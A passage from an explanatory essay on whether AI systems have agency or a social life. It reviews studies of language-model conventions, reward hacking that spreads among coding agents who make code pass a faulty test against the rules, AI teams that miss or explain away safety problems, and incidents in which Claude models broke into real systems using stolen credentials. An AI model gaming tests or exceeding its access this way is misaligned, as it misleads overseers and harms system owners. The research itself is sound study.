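The physicists had never heard of the author or the journal, the journal's authors mostly cited one another, and the paper seemed to be a typical cranky attack on relativity, of an outdated kind. Collins added another reason, that their training had taught them where to direct their attention. He and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make such judgements mainly by talking to one another in small, closed groups. Language models learn mostly from writing and don't take part in these conversations. Even Collins, who spent 45 years among these physicists, thinks he lacks something that an apprenticeship in physics would have given him.

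Collins and Thorne didn't show the fringe paper to any language model, so they can't compare the models with the physicists directly. Instead, in April 2025, they asked models two other questions, one of which was whether vaccines cause autism. They list answers from 19 systems, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok, though their text mentions 18. All the answers were no. The scientific literature overwhelmingly supports that answer, so the result doesn't show whether a model can judge a case that the literature hasn't settled.

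The other question was a new version of the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the other two. A contestant picks door A, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens door C to reveal a goat and offers her the chance to switch to B. She should switch, because A has a 1/3 chance of hiding the car and B now has a 2/3 chance. In the new version, the players are survivors of an apocalypse, who might well prefer a goat because it gives milk and needs no petrol. A player who wants a goat should stay with A, which has a 2/3 chance of hiding one, or ask for C, where she can already see one.

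All 20 models on the panel recommended switching to B. Some mentioned the apocalypse, but none considered that it might change what the contestant wanted. Collins and Thorne also received 14 answers from people. They discarded two that gave no explanation and two that disputed the solution to the original problem. The remaining ten all included the suggestion that a goat might be worth more than a car.

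This result doesn't clearly show that the models lacked socialisation or information. They had almost certainly read that goats give milk and that fuel runs out in disasters, so they probably had the relevant facts but didn't use them. Collins and Thorne describe a simpler cause, overshadowing. People have written so much about some puzzles that a model gives the usual answer and overlooks a changed detail. For example, when asked about a version of Schrödinger's cat in which the cat is dead before it goes into the box, GPT-4o still gave it a 50% chance of being alive.

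Researchers could separate these explanations by asking the same models whether a survivor would rather own a goat or a car. A model that chose the goat would have the insider's knowledge, and the familiar puzzle would have kept the model from using that knowledge. The comparison was also uneven, because Collins and Thorne had just explained the standard solution to the people, so the people had more reason than the models to look for a twist.

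Missing information is a better explanation in the physicists' case, because much of what they knew came from unrecorded conversations. A model that had Collins's list of reasons and could look up the author's record might reject the paper too. Collins and Thorne could reply that no list settles how much self-citation is too much, or when an eccentric deserves a hearing.

Failures like these go out of date quickly. In 2023, ChatGPT failed a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the doors were made of glass, but language models were getting it right a year or so later. Collins and Thorne expected the same to happen with their own puzzle once people had discussed it. They attribute such improvements to new human writing or corrections by developers, rather than to better reasoning. This makes their theory hard to refute, because they can take failures as evidence that models lack socialisation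 while explaining successes as answers the models have read. But they also report that ChatGPT perfectly handled a version Collins made up, in which the goats defecate on their way into the boxes, and they admit that they are puzzled by how it did so.

### Groups that settle on a name

In a naming game, two players score points if they choose the same name. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli used this game to find out whether language models would form conventions without central direction. They repeatedly paired two agents at random from groups of 24. Each agent chose one of ten letters. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. An agent could see the results of its own last five games but nothing about the rest of the group.

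The researchers tested four models that are now old, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama. With each model, the groups settled on a single letter, although no agent earned anything for group-wide agreement. Groups of 200 agents did so about as quickly.

The groups also developed preferences that their members didn't start with. In a game with only the letters Q and M, agents running on Llama 3.1 chose M 51% of the time in their first round, which is consistent with chance, and 56% of the time by the third. This was partly because of how they responded to failure. An agent that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 85% of the time, while one that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45% of the time. Small differences like this built up as the agents played one another. The researchers also planted agents that always used a different letter from the rest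 of the group. Depending on the model and the letter, these agents had to make up 2% to 67% of the group to change its convention.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may recognise the game from their training text and reproduce its known outcome. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that every model they asked described it as a two-player game. The best strategy for two players is to repeat whatever matched first. If all 24 agents had done this, different pairs would have got stuck on different letters. And if the models had been following a memorised script, the planted agents couldn't have changed the convention.

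This answers the objection well, but it suggests the agents had little idea of belonging to a group. The researchers had even asked each model to act as an outside observer and predict a player's next move.

*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) uses a table of how likely each of four models is to choose each of two words, given what it remembers of earlier games. Simulated groups that use only these probabilities, with no language model running, behave almost exactly like groups of real models. A table of probabilities doesn't take part in a social world, so forming a convention in this game can't be enough to count as taking part in one. The game is too simple to reveal the difference between models and tables, and researchers could presumably make a similar table for human players, so the result doesn't show that the models are no better than tables.

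It is also doubtful whether the agreed word is always a norm. *In Search of Machine Normativity* counts something as a norm only if it could have turned out differently. In large enough simulated groups, repeated runs always end with the same word, because the models' preferences from training decide the outcome. The paper calls this "social scaffolding rather than a norm". The group size needed for this ranges from two agents to around ten thousand, depending on the model and the words.

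Agents that earn no points for agreeing may have little influence on one another. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, studied Moltbook, a social network on which about 2.6 million AI agents could post, comment and vote. They define socialisation as a change in an agent's behaviour that comes from sustained interaction with the others, rather than from outside events or the agent's own drift. They found that the agents interacted a great deal but didn't adapt to feedback or to the agents they talked to, and that none remained influential for long.

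### Cheating that spreads

Vaid (2026) came closer to keeping the task the same and changing only what others accept. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents from six leading models. The agents worked on programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade special tricks to get past a test and asked agents to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made its code pass the faulty test, for example by returning the wrong answer that the test required.

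In Vaid's experiments, only 7% of AI agents cheated when they worked alone. When agents saw a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted" in a shared record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. When Vaid kept the same cheat but added a line saying that an audit had reversed its acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw those cheats in the record still cheated. Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which none of the work was labelled, where 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

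The task and the written rule stayed the same, so these agents were responding to what others did and what the system approved. Vaid compares this with research showing that people break rules more often when they see signs that others have broken them. But agents with no teammates also cheated. Of the 68 who read that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who saw an empty record and did not read that sentence. The agents without teammates may have been responding to how their code would be judged, like a student who learns that the examiner checks only the final answer.

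Vaid also considers whether agents copied a cheat because it showed them a method that worked. That would help explain why so many copied rejected cheats, but not why changing the label made so much difference.

Warnings helped if they came early enough. When the record had no labels, a message from an honest teammate about the faulty test and the rule reduced the number of cheats from 54 to 18 out of 84. Once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. An agent that fully accepted the rule as its own wouldn't have needed the warning, though people who sincerely accept a rule also sometimes give in to their colleagues.

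The cheating habit that agents picked up mostly disappeared when the conversation ended, whereas an employee who picks up bad habits in one office is likely to take them to the next. In one experiment, agents moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty record. Of those that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

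Unlike the other models, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. An agent that accepted the rule as its own would do this, but so would one with a strongly trained habit of following written instructions. Vaid notes that other researchers found an earlier Claude model copying teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so a model's resistance to copying cheats may depend on the setting.

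### Problems that nobody fixes

People in groups sometimes fail to act because each person leaves it to the others, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for this among AI agents. They asked either a single agent or a team of one manager and eight programmers to write software for deciding which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection.

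The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Since 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 people, for an average cost of at least

(27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445.

The agents had to choose between catching cases and saving money. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team wrote the software than when a single agent did. The difference was about 35 points for two other models and much smaller for the remaining two.

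Teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete system, to discover that it was missing patients, and to try to fix the problem once they had discovered it. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between the two. The same explanation worked less well for a news recommender, where it consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one model. The study also has two weaknesses. All five models were versions of Claude, and the AI model that classified the agents' behaviour had access to the outcome of each run, which could have influenced its judgements, although it had to support them with quotations.

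Ordinary division of labour could explain some of this. Each programmer had one part of the software to write and couldn't message the others, and Srinivasan and colleagues accept that it can be sensible for an agent to stay within its assignment. Division of labour accounts less well for the agents that found a problem and passed it on or explained it away.

Having agents review one another's work or talk in a group chat didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety, let it change anyone's code, and give the team written safety requirements. This suggests that AI agents respond to roles as well as rules. But the safety lead was responsible only in that it had been given the job, and nobody asked it weeks later why the software had missed a patient, as a hospital might ask a human engineer.

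### Taking part or imitating

Language models learn from text by and about people who follow the crowd, adopt local habits and leave problems to their colleagues. A system that only imitated this text would therefore behave in many of the same ways as a genuine participant. As with the robot that kept moving east, the behaviour fits both imitation and genuine participation, so even a very close resemblance to human groups is weak evidence that AI agents have a social life.

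Imitation can also be a way of joining in. Children copy greetings before they understand them, and other people answer, correct them and come to expect greetings from them. Vaid's agents did something a little like this, because their submissions depended on what their teammates had just done. But most of them never faced the consequences among the same teammates.

A better test would put an AI agent in a workplace for several months, where it would have to learn customs that nobody had written down. The staff could then change one custom without announcing it. If the agent noticed the change, asked about it, and later objected when a newcomer broke the new custom, its behaviour would be much harder to explain as imitation of its training text. Even this wouldn't satisfy Fuchs, who thinks only living things can take part.

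To share a world with people, an AI system must also recognise that they are real. In September 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them online. They tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that their surroundings were real. Anthropic had at first said that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. It later decided that Claude's statements about its beliefs were not enough, alone, to support such strong claims about what it believed.

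The models had received false information, which can mislead people too. A security guard who has been told that tonight's alarm is a drill may be slow to react to smoke. But people rarely have to work out whether the others around them exist. AI systems often do, because developers train and test them in invented settings, where a customer's message may not come from a real customer. A system can respond skilfully to such messages without treating anyone as real. In the most serious of these incidents, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation while using stolen credentials to get into a real company's database.

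## Experiments on what makes people see an agent

People often mistakenly see an agent where there is none. The classic demonstration is a film of about two and a half minutes that Heider and Simmel showed to three groups of undergraduate women in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944). In the film, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move in and around a rectangle, part of which opens and closes like a door. Heider and Simmel made it by cutting the shapes out of cardboard and moving them a short distance between exposures.

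They asked 34 women to write down what happened. All but one described living things doing something. Most saw people, two saw birds, and 19 told a connected story. The exception wrote about a triangle entering a rectangle, but she was calling the triangle "he" by the end.

The other two groups provide weaker evidence, because they were asked about the shapes as if these were people. Heider and Simmel told 36 women to interpret the movements as human actions and asked, for example, what kind of person the big triangle was. Thirty-five described it as aggressive or something similar, and half thought two men were fighting over a woman. Another 44 women saw the film backwards, and all but two still described human actions, though their stories varied much more.

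Heider and Simmel thought particular movements produced these interpretations. The triangles seemed to fight because they struck each other suddenly, and the small triangle and the disc seemed to belong together because they arrived, moved about and left together. Such movements would be relevant under most accounts of agency. Something that keeps chasing a moving target, for instance, appears to meet Dung's condition of minimal goal-directedness. But the cardboard triangle wasn't chasing anything. The goals viewers saw in its movements came from a plot the film-makers had made up.

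Viewers also added details of their own. Of the 36 women, 22 called the disc a girl, a woman or feminine, though nothing about a disc is female. Even Heider and Simmel used words such as "fight" and "chase" in their list of scenes, because they thought a purely geometrical description would be too hard to follow. A description in terms of goals can be the most convenient one even when everybody knows it is false.

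Heider and Simmel said they were testing how viewers' answers depended on what they saw, not whether the answers were correct. The same is true of later experiments on robots and AI. These experiments can show what makes people see a system as an agent, but finding out whether it is one requires examining the system itself.

### Gadgets that do the unexpected

*Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) tested the idea that people see minds in things they can't predict. The researchers reasoned that people want to understand and control their surroundings and know more about human minds than about most other things, so when a machine puzzles them, they explain it as they would explain a person.

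In the first studies, students who had more trouble with their computers were more likely to say that the computer seemed to have a mind of its own (49 students, correlation 0.52) or its own beliefs and desires (63 students, correlation 0.34). But an unreliable computer is also annoying and perhaps old, so these correlations don't show that unpredictability was the cause.

The next study kept the gadgets the same and changed only their descriptions. Thirty-two people read about 30 devices, including Clocky, an alarm clock on wheels. One version said that the owner could program Clocky either to run away or to jump on top of her when she pressed snooze. In the other version, Clocky did one or the other and she could not choose which. Waytz and colleagues asked participants to take the questions literally and rate how far each gadget had a mind of its own, intentions, free will, consciousness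 and emotions, on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 7. The unpredictable gadgets averaged 2.02 and the predictable ones 1.69. The difference was reliable, but both averages are near the bottom of the scale. Most people were denying that the gadgets had minds, a little less firmly when the gadgets were unpredictable.

When 23 other people rated the gadgets in a brain scanner, the unpredictable ones produced more activity in part of the medial prefrontal cortex, an area people use when they think about other minds. This is some evidence that people weren't just using a figure of speech, but it isn't conclusive, because the area is also involved in other tasks, such as processing rewards.

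Waytz and colleagues then had 55 museum visitors ask ten yes-or-no questions of what they were told was the operating system of the robot Asimo. Some visitors got five yeses and five noes, and others got eight of one and two of the other, all in random order. Visitors rated Asimo's human-like mental qualities on a five-point scale. The average rating was 1.87 when the answers were evenly split, 1.57 when they were mostly yes and 1.26 when they were mostly no. The difference between the first two averages could be due to chance.

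Philosophers disagree about whether unpredictability matters to agency, but hardly any would say that random answers are enough. Another of these experiments kept the robot the same and varied whether viewers were paid to predict its behaviour, which no account of agency treats as relevant to whether the robot is an agent. Sixty-three people watched videos of a robot that stopped before it had finished what it was doing. Some were offered a dollar for each correct prediction of what it would do next, while the others just watched. Those who made predictions gave the robot an average of 2.20 out of 7 for mental qualities, compared with 1.65 from the others.

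In their last study, Waytz and colleagues tested the reverse effect. They asked 42 people to think of some things as having human-like minds and to describe others objectively. The things were a puppy, a robot, Clocky and some moving shapes. People felt that they understood and could predict something better when they had treated it as having a mind, though the study did not test whether their predictions were accurate. Still, the result suggests one reason why predictability appears on both sides of the philosophical dispute. People look for a mind when behaviour puzzles them, and the behaviour then seems less puzzling if they think they have found one.

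### A robot that cheats

Some unexpected behaviour also seems to have a purpose. In *No Fair!!*, Short, Hart and colleagues (2010) had people play rock-paper-scissors against a humanoid robot called Nico. Nico either played fairly, announced that it had won when it had lost, or changed its hand gesture to win. The game lasted 20 rounds, with cheating in three, according to Hart's lecture slides in *CS 309 Autonomous Intelligent Robotics*.

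*Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot* (Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues, 2020) reports that people talked more to a robot and credited it with more agency when it cheated at rock-paper-scissors, especially when it cheated by changing its gesture. That makes sense, since a robot that announces the wrong result could have misread somebody's hand. A change from paper to rock after the opponent shows scissors is harder to explain as an error.

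In 2015, Litoiu and colleagues had a robot cheat to win, to lose or to tie. Only cheating to win made people more likely to see it as an agent. Cheating to lose is at least as odd, so surprise alone can't explain the effect. But people may also look harder for a culprit when the cheating makes them lose.

Yasuda and colleagues tested whether any rude behaviour would make people see a robot as an agent. Eighty people each played 30 rounds against a small humanoid robot called NAO. Depending on the player's group, the robot responded to two of its losses by cheating, swearing, insulting the player or, in the control group, stretching its hand. Players spoke 35% of all their words in those two rounds if the robot cheated, 15% if it insulted them, 10% if it swore and 7% if they were in the control group. Afterwards, the players described the robot in writing, and two people who didn't know which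 group each player was in judged whether the description treated it as an agent. Only the cheating group's descriptions did so significantly more often than the control group's. The difference between cheating and the other kinds of rudeness wasn't significant, but with 20 people in each group the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

The method also made a result like this more likely. For example, the coders counted the answer that the robot had "rigged the game in his own favor" as attributing beliefs, intentions or desires. Cheating is hard to report without words like these, so the coders may partly have been recording what the robot did rather than what the player believed about it.

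In *Smart Human, Smarter Robot* (2014), Ullman, Leite and colleagues showed 179 people videos of a game of Battleship in which a robot or a person either played honestly or cheated by moving a ship out of the line of fire. Cheating raised the person's intentionality rating from 5.02 to 5.81 out of 7, and the robot's from 4.91 to 5.29. Presumably nobody doubted that the honest person was an agent, so the rise in his rating suggests that the question measured how deliberate his conduct looked. The robot's rating may have risen for the same reason.

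On most accounts, adjusting one's behaviour in order to win is relevant to agency because it is a sign of goal-directedness. But in Yasuda and colleagues' experiment, someone outside the room operated the robot from a script. The players correctly saw a purpose behind the cheating, but it was the experimenters' purpose.

### Objects that respond

Infants can't answer questions, so researchers watch where they look. Johnson, Slaughter and Carey (1998), in *Whose gaze will infants follow?*, introduced 12-month-olds to an unfamiliar furry object. For some infants, the object beeped and flashed in response to their sounds and movements. When it later turned to one side, these infants tended to look the same way, as if following a person's gaze, even when the object had no face. Infants didn't reliably follow a faceless object whose beeps and flashes were unrelated to what they did.

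Later work extended this to robots. *Children's Developing Beliefs About Agency and Free Will* (Flanagan and Kushnir, 2022) describes an experiment by Meltzoff and colleagues in which 18-month-olds were more likely to follow a robot's gaze if it had responded to other people. In a study of older children by Zaga and colleagues, 8- to 12-year-olds found a ball-shaped robot more lifelike when its movements responded to theirs.

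Floridi and Sanders require an agent to respond to stimuli, while people who think an agent must share a social world require a much richer kind of response. The object in the infant experiment met only the simpler requirement, which a motion-sensitive light also meets. An infant following the object's gaze doesn't show that she takes it for an agent, because she may just have learned that when it turns, there could be something worth looking at.

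Children and adults also differ in how flexible they expect a machine to be. Flanagan and colleagues told five- to seven-year-olds and adults about a robot programmed to play science games, and then said the science game was broken. The children expected the robot to play another game, but the adults expected it to stick to its programming. When playing the science game would make another child cry, about half of the children thought the robot would switch, but the adults did not. An AI agent behaves more as the children expected when it finds another way to run its tests after the usual command stops working. Adults may know more about machines in general and still be wrong about a new kind of machine.

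### Dropping a giraffe and throwing it away

People blame a student who fails an exam because he went out partying, but feel sorry for one who studied hard and lacked the ability to pass. The psychologist Bernard Weiner explained that we think people control how hard they try but not how able they are.

In *When robots appear to have a mind* (2019), Van der Woerdt and Haselager showed 63 people seven videos of a NAO robot failing at a task. In one, the robot had to put a toy giraffe in a box. Half of the participants saw it drop the giraffe on the way, as if it lacked the ability, and the others saw it grip the giraffe properly and then throw it away, as if it were unwilling to make the effort.

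After each video, participants answered questions about whether the robot controlled the situation and could make its own decisions. On a five-point scale of agency, the robot that seemed not to try scored 2.80 and the clumsy one scored 2.12. Participants also blamed the robot that seemed not to try more (2.04 compared with 1.55) and were more disappointed in it. But they weren't angrier with it or more inclined to sell it or put it away, and they were just as willing to help it. Weiner found that people usually get angry at a person who doesn't seem to try, and refuse to help. These participants blamed the robot slightly but didn't react to it as they would to a lazy person, which is closer to Strawson's objective attitude than to resentment.

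Control over one's own behaviour is relevant on nearly any account of agency, and List explicitly requires it. But the videos showed only the appearance of control. Somebody had made the robot throw the giraffe in one version and drop it in the other, so the robot's ability to decide was the same in both.

We also can't be sure that apparent effort caused the difference in people's judgements. Participants found the robot that threw things less predictable, and when van der Woerdt and Haselager controlled for this, the difference in perceived agency shrank and the difference in blame disappeared. The robot that threw things may also have come across as playful or stubborn.

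### Determinism and consciousness

In *Determinism and attributions of consciousness*, Björnsson and Shepherd (2020) used written descriptions instead of robots. They asked people to imagine a humanoid machine that behaves almost exactly like a human. In one version, its mechanisms are deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same behaviour. In another, the same inputs can produce different behaviour. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that the machine was probably conscious.

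The deterministic machine averaged 2.54 and the indeterministic one 4.17. Participants might have been reacting to the mention of conscious decisions in the question, so a second study with 79 people asked only about seeing colours and feeling emotions. The averages were 2.71 and 3.98. In a third study the difference was much smaller, with averages of 3.08 and 3.71.

Björnsson and Shepherd also compared a machine whose behaviour scientists could predict, and therefore often control, with one whose behaviour they couldn't predict. Predictability had no significant effect on judgements of consciousness in either of the two studies that tested it. In the larger study, however, people thought the unpredictable machine had more free will (3.90 compared with 2.91) and deliberated more.

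Waytz and colleagues' results do not necessarily conflict with this, because their unpredictable gadgets were much like Björnsson and Shepherd's indeterministic machine. Clocky, for example, may do two different things when someone presses the same button twice. Waytz and colleagues also combined consciousness, free will and intentions in a single score. People may care less about whether anyone can foresee what a machine will do than about whether it could have done something else.

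To find out why determinism affected judgements of consciousness, Björnsson and Shepherd asked people in their third study whether the machine had free will, deliberated, knew right from wrong, was morally responsible, and acted on beliefs and desires. Determinism lowered all of these ratings. They then compared statistical models of how the answers might have influenced one another. In the best-fitting models, determinism made people doubt the machine's agency, and this doubt made them less willing to call it conscious. Björnsson and Shepherd use "agency" mainly to mean free and responsible action, which is more than agency in the minimal sense.

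The evidence for this route is modest. Participants gave all their ratings together, so the order of causes is inferred from the pattern of answers. The ratings were also so closely related that they may all reflect a single general impression of the machine. In the best-fitting models, some of the influence ran the other way, from consciousness to beliefs and desires.

Determinism matters to agency on Steward's view, but not on List's or Hooker's. It would be an odd guide to whether a language model is conscious, because developers can usually set the same trained model either to choose its most probable next word every time or to pick at random among several probable ones. Judging by this study, people would think the model more likely to be conscious with the random setting.

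Björnsson and Shepherd think their result supports a theory by Arico, Fiala and Nichols. As Sytsma explains in *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind*, the theory is that cues such as a face, interactive behaviour or a distinctive way of moving make people quickly classify something as an agent. This inclines them to attribute all sorts of mental states to it, though they may overrule the inclination if they stop to think. In a study by Arico and colleagues, people answering as fast as they could took longer to deny that insects and plants had feelings than to deny that vehicles did.

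Sytsma's own experiments show how much such findings depend on wording. Fiala, Arico and Nichols described a simple robot, Jimmy, that correctly moved a green box, and asked people to tick the statements that seemed right. Only 7 out of 25 ticked "Jimmy saw green". But when the story was about an ordinary student called Timmy, only 16 out of 28 ticked that he saw green, though surely all of them believed he could see. Sytsma changed the colour to blue and the statement to "Jimmy saw the blue box", and slightly more than half of the participants ticked it. A low score for a machine may therefore reflect the wording of the question as much as people's opinion of the machine.

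### The same model in a different video

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, studied AI systems that people use. In November 2024, they assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch one of three videos, each under five minutes long, or no video. The videos followed Dennett's three stances. One presented language models as machines and explained how they produce text, another presented them as tools for various tasks, and the third presented them as possible companions with intentions of their own. All participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models had each of 40 mental capacities.

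People who had seen the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everybody else. They gave higher ratings for cognitive capacities such as remembering things (5.00 versus 4.47) and for emotional ones (2.15 versus 1.62). The video made no difference to ratings of bodily capacities such as feeling tired. It mentioned five of the 40 capacities, but the effect remained when Chen and colleagues left those out, so people were doing more than repeating what they had heard. They may still have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

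Nothing about the language models differed between the groups, so if agency is a capacity inside a system, the videos changed people's judgements without giving them any evidence about it. The videos might matter more on the status view, because a system's standing among people could begin with how they talk about it. But standing also has to show in how people treat the system, and the videos affected that much less. In August 2025, Chen and colleagues had 604 new participants answer factual questions with the help of a fictitious language model called Theta. The companion video again raised their ratings of mental capacities, but people followed Theta's answers about three-quarters of the time whichever video they had seen. The one clear difference was that those who had watched the machine video were warier when Theta contradicted itself.

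Using the system also seemed to weaken the effect. Among people who saw the companion video, those who rated cognitive capacities after working with Theta's answers gave lower scores than those who rated them before. Half of those answers were inconsistent by design, so the lower scores may reflect disappointment with Theta rather than familiarity with language models.

Chen and colleagues repeated their own finding after nine months, but they think it is unclear how far older results about computers, robots and simple chatbots apply to language models. The experiments above on random answers, cheating and lack of effort all used robots or descriptions of gadgets, not current AI systems. The cheating experiment would be fairly easy to update, because some of Vaid's AI agents forced their code past a faulty test without anyone operating them from another room. Researchers could show people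 what these agents did, alongside agents that reported the test or failed it honestly, and ask which seemed to be acting on purpose. They could then check whether the agents stopped cheating when the reward for passing was removed, which would help show whether people had judged them correctly.

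## What people say about the agency of machines

Experiments on robots and gadgets show what changes people's judgements, but not what people think of the AI systems they hear about or use. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, asked 975 American adults about 14 AI systems, including ChatGPT, Siri and a self-driving Tesla, and about 12 other things ranging from a plate to an adult human. The sample matched the US population in age, sex and ethnicity. Each person rated 13 of the 26 after seeing a picture and reading a two-sentence description of each one.

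Ladak and colleagues measured agency by asking how far the thing could "make plans and work towards goals" and how far it could control itself. They measured experience by asking how far it could feel physical or emotional pain and pleasure. For moral agency, they asked how morally wrong it would be for the thing to harm a person, and how far it would deserve to be held morally responsible for causing a bad outcome. People answered on scales from 0 ("Not at all") to 100 ("A great deal"), and each score is the average of two answers.

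| Score | Lowest of all 26 | Lowest AI system | Highest AI system | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Rock, 4 | Jennie (robot puppy), 22 | Cicero (plays Diplomacy), 39 | 94 |
| Experience | Plate, 4 | Roomba (vacuum cleaner), 5 | Jennie, 17 | 97 |
| Moral agency | Plate, 9 | Roomba, 23 | Self-driving Tesla, 55 | 94 |

People rated all 14 AI systems higher in agency than the rock, the plate, the hard drive and the river, but lower than the ant. AgentGPT, which splits a goal into subtasks and works through them, is the closest of the 14 to a present-day AI agent, and people rated it about as highly as a chicken.

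Cicero, a program that negotiates with other players in a board game, scored clearly below the ant but not significantly below a human toddler. Toddlers are bad at planning and self-control, so a low score on these questions makes sense for them, but a toddler who throws a cup across the room is still acting. The score therefore measures some abilities that agents have to different degrees, and a low score doesn't mean that people think a thing isn't an agent.

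People's ratings of agency and experience also diverged. Jennie, a robot puppy that responds to stroking, scored lowest of the AI systems for agency and highest for experience. People rated ChatGPT well above a rock for agency, but thought it no more capable than a rock of feeling pleasure or pain.

People ranked a machine much higher in an earlier survey, reported by Heather Gray and colleagues in 2007. They placed a social robot between a young chimpanzee and a five-year-old child for agency, though they thought it had about as much experience as a dead person. That survey used a different robot and mostly different questions. A machine's rank among the animals probably depends a good deal on what researchers ask and what else is on their list.

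### The car and the chimpanzee

The self-driving Tesla had the highest moral agency score of any AI system, and its score wasn't significantly different from a chimpanzee's. Ladak and colleagues write that people rated the car just as morally responsible for harm as a chimpanzee. This claim is a little stronger than their measure supports, because only one of the two questions behind the score was about responsibility. Someone who thinks crashes are terrible could answer that it would be very wrong for a car to harm a person, without thinking that the car would be responsible.

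Cicero's results make this reading more plausible. It was rated highest for agency but well below the Tesla for moral agency, even though its description said it could use deceptive strategies. Cicero deceives people in a game, whereas a car can kill them, so people may have been rating how much harm each system could do as well as how much it could be at fault.

The AI systems that people credited with more agency also tended to get higher scores for moral agency, but the link was weaker than for humans, animals and the other things. Ladak and colleagues had worried that if people saw a chatbot or a car as having about as much moral agency as a corporation, responsibility might shift away from its developers, but companies still scored well above every AI system on this measure.

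### Who else gets the blame

Other researchers describe a particular wrong and ask people who is to blame. In an experiment by Stuart and Kneer, a person, a corporation or a robot decides to use a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. People put some blame on the robot, but less than on the person or the corporation. Monroe and colleagues described a range of violations and found that people rated an "advanced robot" close to the middle of the blame scale.

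*Folk Understanding of Artificial Moral Agency* (Noh, 2025) compares a meta-analysis of psychological experiments with a functionalist conception of moral agency. On this conception, we should count some existing AI systems as moral agents because doing so benefits the people their actions affect. The humans who helped cause those actions can then be praised, blamed or sanctioned, even if they never intended what the system did.

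Noh finds that ordinary judgements fit this conception closely. People treat some real AI systems as moral agents even when they don't think the systems are conscious or have free will. They also spread responsibility among users, programmers and manufacturers, even when they don't think these people did anything wrong.

This doesn't show that ordinary people are functionalists, since the two may agree about who should pay for different reasons. A functionalist spreads responsibility because doing so helps those affected. Someone filling in a questionnaire may simply feel that a company ought to pay for what its product does, much as a dog's owner pays for a coat the dog has torn.

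People seem willing to hold a machine somewhat responsible without thinking that it feels or chooses freely, but they become more willing if they think it does. In Ladak and colleagues' data, AI systems that people credited with more conscious experience got higher moral agency scores, and this link was about as strong as the one between perceived agency and those scores. Björnsson and Shepherd found that people rated a machine lower on both free will and responsibility when they learned that it was deterministic.

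Noh's finding about shared blame is relevant to the worry that companies will escape blame by calling their systems agents. If people still blame the manufacturer when they blame the machine, the label doesn't remove the manufacturer's blame, though it could reduce it. To test this, researchers would need to describe the same accident twice, once with an AI system and once with an ordinary tool, and compare how much people blame the manufacturer in each case.

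### Surveys about consciousness

The largest recent survey to put the same questions to AI researchers and the public, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), covers experience rather than agency. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 researchers who had published at major AI conferences and 825 American adults. They told respondents that having subjective experience means experiencing the world "from a single point of view", which includes perceiving things and feeling pleasure or pain.

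Some respondents gave the probability that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by various dates. The median answer for 2024 was 1% among researchers and 5% among the public. The medians were 25% and 30% for 2034, and 70% and 60% for 2100. Other respondents had to name the year by which the probability would reach a given level. For a 50% probability, the median answer was 2050 in both groups, but these respondents couldn't answer "never", which may have made their forecasts earlier.

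Other surveys from the same period seem to disagree about how many people think current AI systems are sentient or conscious. In a representative American survey by Anthis and colleagues, 10% of people thought ChatGPT was sentient. According to Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*, most participants in a 2024 study credited systems like ChatGPT with conscious experience, and heavier users were more likely to do so.

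Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as a yes. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, the public's median estimate of the probability that a conscious AI system already existed was 5%. A newspaper could truthfully report either that most people don't rule out conscious AI or that most think it very unlikely.

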